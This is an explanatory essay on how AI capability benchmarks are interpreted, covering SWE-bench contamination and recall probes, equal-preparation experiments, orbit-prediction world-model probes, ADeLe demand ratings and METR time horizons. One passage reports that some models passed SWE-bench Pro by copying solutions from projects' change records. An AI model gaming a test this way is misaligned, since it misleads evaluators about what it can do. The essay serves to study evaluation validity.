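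OpenAI chose these items because a model had trouble with them, so the 59.4 percent figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty items are 16.4 percent of all 500, and the items OpenAI did not audit may include more. Epoch AI had estimated that 5 to 10 percent were flawed, but it now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

A system that solved everything except the 82 faulty items would score 83.6 percent, so the best systems may have been close to the highest score possible from the reports alone. On their own, the faulty tests made models look less capable than they were.

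Contamination can instead raise scores, because a model that has memorized the original fix may meet a requirement that was never stated. GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a new parameter called "edit_only", which the report did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the idea that Django might have added such a parameter around version 4.1. If GPT-5.2 would have failed all 31 items without such knowledge, the knowledge added 6.2 points to its score. But some of these successes may have been good guesses, and memorization may also have helped on ordinary items, which this figure leaves out.

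OpenAI also looked for direct signs of memorization. It gave GPT-5 the details of each item, including the fix, and up to 15 turns to get another model to reveal what it remembered. The published examples come from three models:

- GPT-5.2 saw the item's number and part of its title, which said that Django shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It produced the exact condition that the developers had added. This condition also covered a missing password, which the hint did not mention.
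- Gemini 3 Flash saw only the number of the item about line breaks in usernames. It described the fault and gave the corrected pattern.
- Claude Opus 4.5 saw a short description of a change to the astronomy library Astropy. It named the file and quoted the affected lines, including a comment, almost word for word.

The third example is weaker evidence than the other two. The fix was to delete those lines, so they were in the old code that a system receives when it attempts the item. Claude Opus 4.5 could have quoted them without having seen the fix.

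OpenAI concluded that progress on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it during training. The audit supports a more limited conclusion, that all three models had seen some of the material and that this probably helped with some faulty items. OpenAI also reported evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, but it did not publish how much more likely, or what share of items each model could recall. A model may also remember a fix it could have worked out itself.

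Exposure to the solutions alone is also unlikely to explain the rise in scores since 2024. When OpenAI released the benchmark, it warned that the web text used to train models probably already contained the fixes, yet GPT-4o solved only a third of the items. Later models may have been trained on more copies or memorized them better, but they may also have become better at programming.

### Scores on SWE-bench Pro

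A newer benchmark might help separate these explanations. In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The same probing had found fewer and milder signs of memorization there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months.

The new tasks were also harder, so the low early scores do not show that SWE-bench Verified had exaggerated what models could do. The later scores are hard to interpret too. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after finding that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken, or 27.4 percent in its more cautious count. That cautious count includes about 4 percent with tests so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass. Most of the other 23 percent had unstated requirements or misleading instructions.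 A system that failed all of that 23 percent would score at most 77 percent, which is below the best score. If the count is right, the best system must have passed some of these tasks by guessing or by knowing something that was not in the instructions.

Models can also get a benchmark's solutions from outside their training data. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

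### Three versions of "different training"

Asking what a model would have scored with different training can mean at least three things. Its developer could have removed only the 500 reports and their fixes, which would measure the effect of leaked answers. It could also have removed everything written about the 12 projects after each fault was reported, including release notes and later versions of the code. That would remove leaked information, but also knowledge that a professional programmer would be expected to have. Or it could have given every model the same amount of practice at repairing software, to see whether some models score higher only because they have practiced more.

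### Giving every model the same preparation

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) investigates the third version using the general-knowledge exam MMLU and the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K. It distinguishes training on the test items from training on the test task, which is any training that prepares a model for that kind of test. For example, some developers include questions with answers in their pretraining data, and others choose the data that give the best benchmark results.

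They tested 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, none of which had been fine-tuned, and fitted this equation:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here r is the accuracy of random guessing, C is the computing power used in pretraining, and c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing. α is how fast accuracy rises beyond that point. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models over older ones with the same computing power. This advantage was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

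The researchers could not undo the practice that newer models had already had, so they gave all the models more. They trained each model for three passes over about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before testing it on MMLU, and over about 600,000 mathematics problems before testing it on GSM8K. Older models improved a great deal and newer ones improved little, which eliminated the newer models' advantage on both benchmarks. Scores still rose with computing power, so the extra training had not made all models equal.

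Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, the researchers gave the extra training to copies of the older models, and the copies gained an advantage over the originals similar to the newer models' advantage. In the second, they then gave both groups the same training, and the advantage disappeared.

The other experiment changed the format of two benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. These are usually scored by which answer text the model gives the highest probability, and newer models had no significant advantage when scored this way. When the researchers listed the answers as options A to D, as in MMLU, newer models had a large advantage. Their advantage on MMLU disappeared when it was scored by the probability of the answer text. Newer models had therefore mostly become better at multiple-choice tests, and memorized MMLU answers were probably not the main reason for their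 higher scores.

The same extra training reduced the advantage on five other benchmarks, but did not always remove it:

| Benchmark | Newer models' advantage after equal training | Still statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MuSR | Almost zero | No |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 40% smaller | No |
| MATH (hardest problems) | 33% smaller | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | 19% smaller | Yes |

The newer models' remaining advantage may be partly due to practice questions that didn't match the test format. MMLU-Pro has ten answer options per question, while most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the advantage fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer statistically significant. But newer models may also be better in ways that this training could not provide.

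The method assumes that the extra training leaves all models equally prepared, and that practice after pretraining has the same effect as practice during it. The older models may have improved because practice on 600,000 mathematics problems revealed a skill they already had, or because it taught them the skill, much as C. B. Martin's imaginary device makes a dead wire live when someone touches it. Either way, the newer models could solve the problems. The result undermines only the inference that they had a greater general capacity for the same computing power.

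### Later work on equal preparation

In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) gave models less opportunity to learn new skills from the training. They trained each model with reinforcement learning on a single solved example, then on the benchmark's questions without the answers. In the second stage, the model answered each question several times and was rewarded for each answer that matched its most common one.

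Wang and Heckel compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. In published results, the fine-tuned versions scored 27 points higher on average, but the gap almost vanished after Wang and Heckel's preparation. A model can hardly learn much new mathematics from one solved example and its own answers, so the original model probably had most of the skill already. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's solutions, kept an advantage, so some fine-tuning seems to add ability.

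Wang and Heckel also found a weakness in the earlier method. The same small model's score on a mathematics benchmark varied by more than 16 points depending on which of four data sets they used for its 1,000 practice examples.

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) gave 61 models equal preparation for 24 benchmarks by training every model on each benchmark's practice set. Before this training, two benchmarks typically put about 76 percent of pairs of models in the same order. Afterward, they agreed on about 88 percent, and the first principal component of the scores accounted for 86 percent of the variation.

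This suggests that differences in preparation partly hide the general factor across language models. But the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so the first component may mostly reflect size and the amount of pretraining. The study does not show whether a factor this dominant would appear among models of similar size.

### Planting test items

The researchers who contaminated copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct planted test items during fine-tuning to measure the effect of leaked answers. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) did this during pretraining, with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000 test problems in the mathematics benchmark MATH. Up to 10 copies had little effect on the share of problems solved, but the share jumped at around 100 copies. It fell back to almost zero when the researchers reworded the problems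 or changed the numbers.

These models had memorized the solutions and learned nothing that carried over to other problems. However, the largest had only 344 million parameters and could solve almost none of the problems without training on their solutions. A more capable model might learn something more general from the same training data.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found such an effect in Olmo 3, a model with 7 billion parameters and public training data. They studied exact copies of test items and also semantic duplicates, which pose essentially the same problem in different words. They fine-tuned the model on duplicates of half the items in a benchmark and tested it on both halves. This is how its accuracy changed on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises:

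| Training material | Gain on the half with duplicates | Gain on the other half |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 17 points | 9 points |
| Semantic duplicates | 2 points | 7 points |

On the reasoning benchmark MuSR, both kinds of duplicate raised accuracy by about 20 points on both halves. Scores on related benchmarks mostly did not rise, but some of these were poor comparisons, such as the one for MuSR, which was so hard that Olmo 3 scored close to chance. Still, the results show that a model can improve on items it has never seen by learning patterns specific to a benchmark.

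Spiesberger and colleagues also searched Olmo 3's training data and found semantic duplicates of every MBPP item and of 76 percent of the items in a competitive programming benchmark. No standard filter removed more than 6.5 percent of these duplicates. The model may still be able to program. One MBPP exercise is to flatten a nested list, which human programmers also learn from published examples. But success on familiar exercises is weak evidence that a model can write unfamiliar programs.

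The effect of a leak can also fade. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that individual examples can matter a lot in some training runs and hardly at all in runs with much more data. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with seven benchmarks. The gain in score grew with the number of times an item appeared, and further training could erase it. Finding an item in a model's training data therefore does not show how much the item raised the score.

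The calculation also needs care. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) describes an experiment that planted 200 items from a reading benchmark, held out another 200, and trained matching copies of a model with and without the planted items. It measured the effect as:

D = (planted − held-out, contaminated copy) − (planted − held-out, clean copy)

Each bracket is the difference between a copy's results on the two groups of items. Subtracting the clean copy's difference corrects for any difference in difficulty between the groups. But D doesn't measure any gain that the two groups share. In the MuSR experiment, both halves improved by about 20 points, so D would be close to zero. Researchers therefore also need to compare the two copies' scores on the held-out items.

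### What outsiders can do instead

Outsiders can rarely run such experiments on leading models. They can choose which items to examine, but to change how many of those items were in the training data, they would have to train another model, which requires the developer's data and methods and a great deal of computing power. Equal preparation requires less, but outsiders would still need permission to train the model further. They mostly rely on three substitutes.

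One remedy is to use items written after the model's training ended, such as newly reported software faults. The model cannot have memorized their fixes, but the new items may be harder or easier than the old ones, and they stop being new once developers train the next model. New items also do not correct for practice on similar tasks. The organizers of a public leaderboard considered the MuSR benchmark too recent to be contaminated, yet newer models had an advantage on it that disappeared when older and newer models were given equal training.

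Another remedy is a private test set, such as GSM1k in mathematics. But outsiders cannot check private questions for mistakes, and OpenAI's audits show that expert reviewers can miss many mistakes. Testing a model that runs only on its developer's computers also means sending the questions to that developer.

The third is a recall probe like OpenAI's, which needs only ordinary access to the model. If a model reproduces details it could not have inferred, it has almost certainly seen them. If it fails to reproduce them, it may still have learned from a semantic duplicate, or the prompts may have been unsuitable. An outsider could also check whether a model solves more of the items it can recall than of the others. But a well-known bug in popular software may be easier both to remember and to fix, so even a large difference would not show how much the model's memory had raised its score.

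## A model that predicts orbits without recovering the law of gravity

In the cases so far, researchers used a system's scores to predict how it would do on other tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), the system itself makes the predictions. Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a model to predict the positions of planets and asked whether it had learned the law of gravity or only a regularity in the shapes of orbits. A model that had learned the law should also be able to use it to predict other quantities, such as the force on a planet.

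### Accurate predictions without a force

The training data described 10 million simulated solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. The systems varied in their masses and in the size and elongation of their orbits. Each system became a sequence of 1,000 observations of the bodies' coordinates, at intervals of either a week or six months. The model was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 109 million parameters. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the model learned to predict the next bin much as a language model predicts the next word.

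On new solar systems, the model's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. One step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet didn't move. At 100 steps, it was still about 1,100 times smaller.

Johannes Kepler also predicted the planets very accurately, in the early 17th century, without a law of gravity. He found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and that the line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. A few observed positions determine the ellipse, and the rule about areas gives the timing. Isaac Newton later explained both rules by a force:

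F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The simulation ignored the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an exact ellipse. A model that could only continue ellipses could therefore have predicted all of them.

A wrong force law can produce the right orbit. Gallo, Anselmi and Lazzari (2026), in *The Dynamics of Discoverability*, give the example of a planet in a circular orbit. Gravity accelerates it toward the star by GM/r², where M is the star's mass, and a spring would accelerate it by kr. If k = GM/R³, the two accelerations are equal at distance R, and no amount of data from an orbit of that radius can distinguish them. A planet twice as far away would have a year 2.8 times as long under gravity, but the same year on a spring. The simulated orbits came in many sizes, so they ruled out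 a spring, but not a model that had learned only Kepler's laws.

### The inductive bias probe

A learning system's inductive bias is its tendency to extend limited data in some ways rather than others. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a model that has learned a law should extend a few new examples as the law would. Their simplest case is a walker on a line with five positions. The walker starts at position 1 and can move right, move left or stay. "Right, stay" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2. After training a model to predict the next move in such sequences, they apply the probe:

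1. Specify what the model should have learned. Here it is that only the walker's current position, called the state, matters.
2. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and label 100 sequences accordingly.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on those 100 examples, then use it to label new sequences.
4. Repeat this with 100 sets of random labels, starting from a fresh copy each time.
5. Compare the labels that the copies give to pairs of new sequences.

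If m(x) is the label that a copy gives to sequence x, the comparison produces two measures:

respecting state = P(m(x) = m(x′)) for pairs that end in the same state

distinguishing state = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′)) for pairs that end in different states

Both measures are needed, because a copy that gave every sequence the same label would score perfectly on the first and fail the second. Vafa and colleagues scale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

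For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. These are continuous, so the researchers replaced the random labels with random weighted sums of them. They compared the model with an "oracle", a simple program that received the true state. The fine-tuned copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for those in very similar states.

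### Forces and formulas

Vafa and colleagues also tested directly whether the model could predict the force. They fine-tuned it on the orbits of our solar system, giving it the true force for 1 percent of the observations, and it predicted the rest poorly. The oracle did well with the same amount of data, so the task was feasible for a system that used the state.

They then fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the force in 9,000 simulated systems and tested it on 1,000 others, giving it two force values from each test system. Masses do not change during an orbit, so the model only had to predict how the force varied with distance. They then used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits the data, on five samples of the model's predictions. The table shows the formulas without constant factors.

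| Source of the formula | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| Sample 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

The formulas for samples 2, 3 and 5 do not include distance. Their values always lie between 0.54 and 1, so the strongest force could be at most 1.9 times the weakest. Under Newton's law, doubling the distance alone cuts the force to a quarter. The same search, applied to the oracle's predictions, found Newton's law in all five samples.

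Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. That conclusion is less certain than the conclusion that the model did not apply Newton's law. The five samples were random draws from one test set. If the model's predictions followed no simple formula, the search for a formula would probably produce a different poor approximation for each sample.

A model trained only on pairs of bodies with similar masses did little better. Its formula was m₁/exp(r), which at least decreases with distance.

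### Othello and the walker

The researchers also applied the probe to Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. They trained a transformer on lists of moves from 20 million games. The state here is the arrangement of discs on the board.

| Transformer | Top prediction is a legal move | Respecting state | Distinguishing state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker with five positions | 100% | 0.48 | 0.68 |
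| Othello | 99.9% | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Othello, no training on games | – | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Training on the games therefore improved neither measure. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the model groups boards by the moves they allow, which is enough to predict legal moves. Its score for distinguishing boards was 0.46 for boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different ones.

However, training on games taught the model something useful about the board. After being fine-tuned to determine which player had more discs, it was right 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for a transformer that had not first been trained on games. A model can therefore do badly on the probe and still have learned a good deal about the state.

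### What fine-tuning may miss

Fine-tuning changes the model, so it may damage the knowledge it is meant to reveal. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment and looked for the force inside the unchanged model. They used a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal activations with weights fitted to match a known quantity. The table shows how well several methods predicted the force in systems outside the training range.

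| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw coordinates | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged model | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 0.05 |

Fine-tuning the whole model had weakened its internal record of the planets' speed and distance. Internò and colleagues attribute this to narrow data, because every star in their copy of the fine-tuning set had the same mass. This could explain the failure on our solar system. It is a less convincing explanation for the formulas in the earlier table, since Vafa and colleagues report varying the star's mass tenfold in the simulated systems.

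The unchanged model contained a lot of information about the force, but not an exact law. The linear probe's average error was 24.5 percent. Symbolic regression on the probe's predictions gave 1/r² plus a leftover term that depended on distance and the star's mass. In Newton's law, the masses multiply 1/r².

A linear probe can also find information that the model does not use. One way to check is to edit the activations so that they represent a different state and see whether the model's predictions change accordingly. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes earlier work in which editing the represented board changed the moves that an Othello model predicted. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) reports a different result for a simulated world of moving discs. Linear probes could read the discs' positions from the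 model, but edits based on those probes failed to move the discs in its predictions. Overwriting a whole layer did work, apparently because it approximated the model's partly formed version of the next frame. A similar test for orbits would edit the encoded force and check whether the predicted path bends as it should.

Vafa and colleagues chose fine-tuning because researchers can decode many quantities from a model without learning which ones it uses. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says the question is whether models have made the leap from predictions to world models, not whether they can. The two sets of results are compatible because a model can encode the force approximately without using it to learn a new task. The failure matters to a scientist who wants to adapt the model to a new problem, but it is not evidence that the model contains no trace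 of the law.

### Large language models

Another objection is that the orbit model was small and trained only on coordinates. Vafa and colleagues therefore tested three general-purpose models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and asked it to predict the remaining values. They did not tell the models that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor.

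Newton's law makes this task easy, because the force multiplied by the squared distance from the sun is constant. In the published example, the sun is at the origin and the force at (−26.06, −7.01) is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵. The squared distance is 26.06² + 7.01² = 728.3, so the constant is 728.3 × 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.02118. At (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is 656.5, so the force is 0.02118/656.5 = 3.23 × 10⁻⁵.

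Newton's law must have appeared many times in the training text of all three models, so their failure doesn't show that they never learned it. They may not have recognized that it applied or, in Harding and Sharadin's terms, may not have been trying to calculate a force. A current model that can run code might well test an inverse-square formula on the ten known values, so these results are a poor guide to what such models can do.

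### Training that brings out the force

Orbits contain enough information to recover the law of gravity. *NestyNet. IV. Laws Chosen by Nothing in Advance* (2026) reports that a program designed to find equations recovered the inverse-square law from the orbits of 308 asteroids. The law also held for the 31 asteroids left out of the fitting.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the transformer's failure partly to the bins. Each bin starts with a random internal representation, so the model has to learn from the data which bins are close together in space. In the model that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these representations with an R² of only 0.86, which would make distances hard to calculate.

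Liu and colleagues instead gave transformers the coordinates as continuous numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They used simpler data, with one planet orbiting a fixed sun. What the models encoded then depended on how many past positions they could see:

| Positions visible | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
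| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The reason is clear from an approximation that holds for a short time step Δt:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A model given only two positions has to compute the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. With 100 positions it can fit an ellipse instead. Models given more positions made better long-range predictions, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing the most accurate model would therefore have favored Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses over Newton's description in terms of force.

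A sudden push to the planet would distinguish two kinds of model. If a planet in a circular orbit sped up by 10 percent, its year would become 42 percent longer. A model that calculated the force from the last two positions could predict the new orbit after two observations following the push. A model that fitted a single ellipse to the whole history would predict the wrong orbit, because it would combine positions from before and after the push.

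Even a model that passed this test might not have learned how the force depends on mass, because the sun's mass never varied in Liu and colleagues' data.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the bins and changed the training. Their model predicted a planet's movement relative to its star, and also learned to predict how its internal representation of the planet would change from one moment to the next. They then fine-tuned the whole model on 25 force values per orbit and measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. The average was 0.544, compared with 0.337 for an ordinary model. When they doubled the star's mass without further fine-tuning, the averages fell to 0.413 and 0.271.

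This is a real improvement on the kind of test that Vafa and colleagues used, although it comes from a single training run. The predicted directions were still far off, since a cosine of 0.544 is what a constant error of 57 degrees would give. As in Liu and colleagues' experiment, the model that did best on forces was not the best at predicting orbits. Another of Christou and colleagues' models, which used the distances and relative motion between bodies, had less than half that model's squared error in ordinary orbit prediction.

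## Predicting success from difficulty measured in advance

Researchers can measure what a task demands before any system attempts it, then use that measurement to predict which tasks a system will solve. They can do this even for legal questions and software faults, where no law gives an exact standard for judging answers, as Newton's law did for Vafa and colleagues. This design follows from treating a capability as a disposition. It also avoids inferring a task's difficulty from the failures that the difficulty is meant to explain. One project rates each task on 18 scales, and another measures how long a skilled person needs to complete it.

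### Rating an item's demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of items called ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". *Nature* published a later version of the paper in April 2026. The items are rated on 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and understanding other people's minds, five cover branches of knowledge, and two, atypicality and volume, cover features that can make an item harder whatever its subject. Atypicality is how unlikely the item is to have appeared in textbooks, in tests or on the web, so a low rating indicates possible contamination. Volume rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs to read and finish the task.

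Ratings run from 0, for no demand, to "5 or above". Each scale has a rubric that describes every level and gives three example items for each. A question might state that all A are B, some B are C, no C are D, and every D is an E, and ask how A relates to E. It might get level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for understanding minds. Another question might say that Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and ask where Sally will look. It might get level 4 for understanding minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. Each item also gets a number from 0 to 100 for how hard the answer is to guess. A question with four answer options gets 75.

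GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing nearly 290,000 ratings. As a check, five people rated a sample and then revised their ratings to reach a consensus. The rank correlation between their consensus and GPT-4o's ratings ranged from 0.75 to 0.94, depending on the scale.

### From ratings to an ability level

Zhou and colleagues estimate a system's ability on one scale by calculating its success rate at each level of demand and fitting a logistic curve. They define the ability as the level where the curve crosses 50 percent. Because most items make several demands, they include an item at a given level only if none of its other demands is higher. For Llama-3.1-405B and knowledge of natural science, this left about 3,800 items, and the curve crossed 50 percent at level 4.3. We should therefore expect the model to solve more than half the items at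 level 3 and fewer than half at level 5.

The model's average score on these items was 62 percent. Adding hundreds of copies of the level-5 items would lower the average to below 40 percent, but the success rate at each level and the ability estimate would stay the same. Testing more systems would also leave the ability estimate unchanged, though it could change a score from factor analysis or the Epoch Capabilities Index.

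Zhou and colleagues estimated such profiles for 15 language models. Larger models had more knowledge. Models trained to reason step by step were better at logic and mathematics, and also at understanding minds, although only about 300 items tested that ability.

The strongest models still solved a good share of the level-5 items, so their curves might not reach 50 percent within the range of the data. The researchers added an artificial point with zero success at level 20 and gave it half the weight in the fit. Ability estimates above 5 therefore depend on this assumption as well as on the models' results.

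### Accuracy on new items, tasks and benchmarks

For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a predictor on the 19 numbers for each item and whether the model had solved it. The predictor was a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees. A tree might separate items with a logic rating of 4 or more from the rest, and then divide each group by atypicality.

They compared it with two predictors that used the text of the question instead of the ratings. One was a random forest using word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The other was a language model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict success.

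The table gives two measures, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones. The first is the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen item the model solved than to a randomly chosen item it failed. Guessing or predicting the model's average score for every item would give 0.5. The second, in brackets, is the typical gap between predicted and actual success rates, in percentage points.

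| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from the same tasks | 0.84 (1.1) | 0.81 (3.2) | 0.84 (4.3) |
| Items from tasks left out of training | 0.81 (2.2) | 0.74 (4.7) | 0.79 (7.5) |

When the researchers left out whole benchmarks, the ratings-based predictor's figures were 0.75 and about 4 points, and the other two predictors did much worse. The ratings thus had little advantage on familiar material, but their advantage grew as the material became less familiar, probably because the other predictors had learned features of the wording that happened to go with success in particular benchmarks.

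Leaving out whole benchmarks is close to a test on new kinds of task. This predictor needed no results on the omitted benchmark, whereas methods for filling in missing scores need other systems' results on it. But the benchmarks were all collections of text questions, mostly from recent AI conferences. The decline was also largest for reasoning models, the kind developers now mostly build. Zhou and colleagues attribute this largely to a shortage of items hard enough to make those models fail.

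They also found that six of the scales predicted success nearly as well as all 18. The results are therefore good evidence that the ratings capture something about difficulty that carries over between benchmarks, but weaker evidence that the scales correspond to 18 separate abilities.

### Benchmarks that do not match their labels

The ratings can also show what a benchmark demands before anyone runs it. Ideally, a benchmark for logical reasoning would include items at many levels of logical demand and require little else. Zhou and colleagues found that many benchmarks don't meet one of these two requirements. A set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also made considerable demands on almost every other scale. The reasoning section of LiveBench had the same problem. TimeQA, TempReason and TimeDial, which are meant to test reasoning about time, covered such a narrow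 range of difficulty that they could hardly distinguish a good system from a very good one.

A low score on the civil service questions could therefore come from poor comprehension or missing knowledge. If someone averages ten such benchmarks and labels the result "reasoning", the label describes what the designers intended to test better than what the items require.

### Doubts about the ratings

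GPT-4o rated the items and was also one of the 15 models tested, so its ratings might reflect what is difficult for GPT-4o in particular. Its results were the easiest to predict, but this is not a sign of bias, because they were also the easiest for the two predictors that did not use its ratings. It is less clear how well a model can rate items that it can't solve. Agreement with people's ratings doesn't settle this, because people may also misjudge problems they can't solve. Nor does that agreement show that the features people find demanding are the ones that make language models fail. For example, many models have had trouble counting letters, which is easy for people.

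A more serious problem is that demands tend to occur together. Ratings for forming new concepts correlated above 0.8 with ratings on some other scales, including logical reasoning. The researchers' way of selecting items reduces this problem but does not remove it, because an item rated level 4 for natural science may also be rated level 4 for logic. If a model fails that item because of the logic, its curve for natural science still falls.

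Zhou and colleagues say that their method allows causal explanation, and that one can ask what would happen if an item's demand were lower. However, the predictor learned from unaltered items. To test a causal claim, researchers could write two versions of a physics problem, the second of which supplies the necessary formula and so requires less knowledge but the same reasoning. If a model's success rate rose on the second version by the amount its curve for natural science predicts, we would have much better evidence that knowledge was the obstacle.

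Volume is easy to change on its own. Ten simple additions scored as a single item take longer than one addition and give more chances for error, but the arithmetic is no harder. Nobody has an equally simple way to change a demand such as critical thinking without changing others.

### METR's time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, uses a measure much like Zhou and colleagues' scale for volume. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 percent time horizon, which is the time skilled people need for tasks that a system has a 50 percent chance of completing. It does not measure how long the system works. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

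By early 2026, METR's suite had 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging from single steps that take a few seconds to projects that take more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For 29 percent of the tasks, it had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate. Each AI system then attempts each task several times.

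METR (2026), in a note on its modeling assumptions, gives this formula for a system's chance of success:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the task's length, h is the system's 50 percent horizon, and β is how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. The formula has the same form as the Rasch model, with log h as ability and log t as difficulty. But t comes from timing people, so METR has to estimate only h and β, which it can do separately for each system.

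METR put the 50 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and a β of 0.6 roughly matches its other results. For a one-hour task, 0.6 × (log 12 − log 1) is 1.49, so the predicted chance of success is 1/(1 + exp(−1.49)), or 82 percent. For a four-hour task it is 66 percent. The system should therefore succeed at least 80 percent of the time only on tasks of up to about 1.2 hours, a tenth of its 50 percent horizon.

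### Whether length causes failure

A task's length could cause failure directly, since errors accumulate over many steps even when no step is hard. Long tasks may also need rarer knowledge or a plan nobody has published. Either would slow people down too, so the time people take would predict failure without causing it.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results suggesting that success depends heavily on something other than task length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that were 90 minutes to three hours long, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance of success on every attempt, nearly all of these tasks would have shown mixed results.

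*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 systems. A system's attempts at a task all had the same outcome in 83 percent of cases, compared with the roughly 60 percent expected if task length alone determined the chance of success and attempts were independent.

They also replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. The curve rose fairly steadily over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that took people up to 15 times as long were hardly any harder for AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flat region is hard to explain if length itself causes failure, unless the shorter tasks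 there are harder in other ways.

The relation between how long a task takes humans and whether AI succeeds at it is also weaker outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding of a low correlation on questions about videos, and another group's similar result for a broad range of paid work.

A good fit does not reveal the mechanism either. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted two curves to language models' results on a set of mathematical programming problems. One was METR's, and the other assumed the chance of success decays exponentially with human time. The two curves ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave similar horizons.

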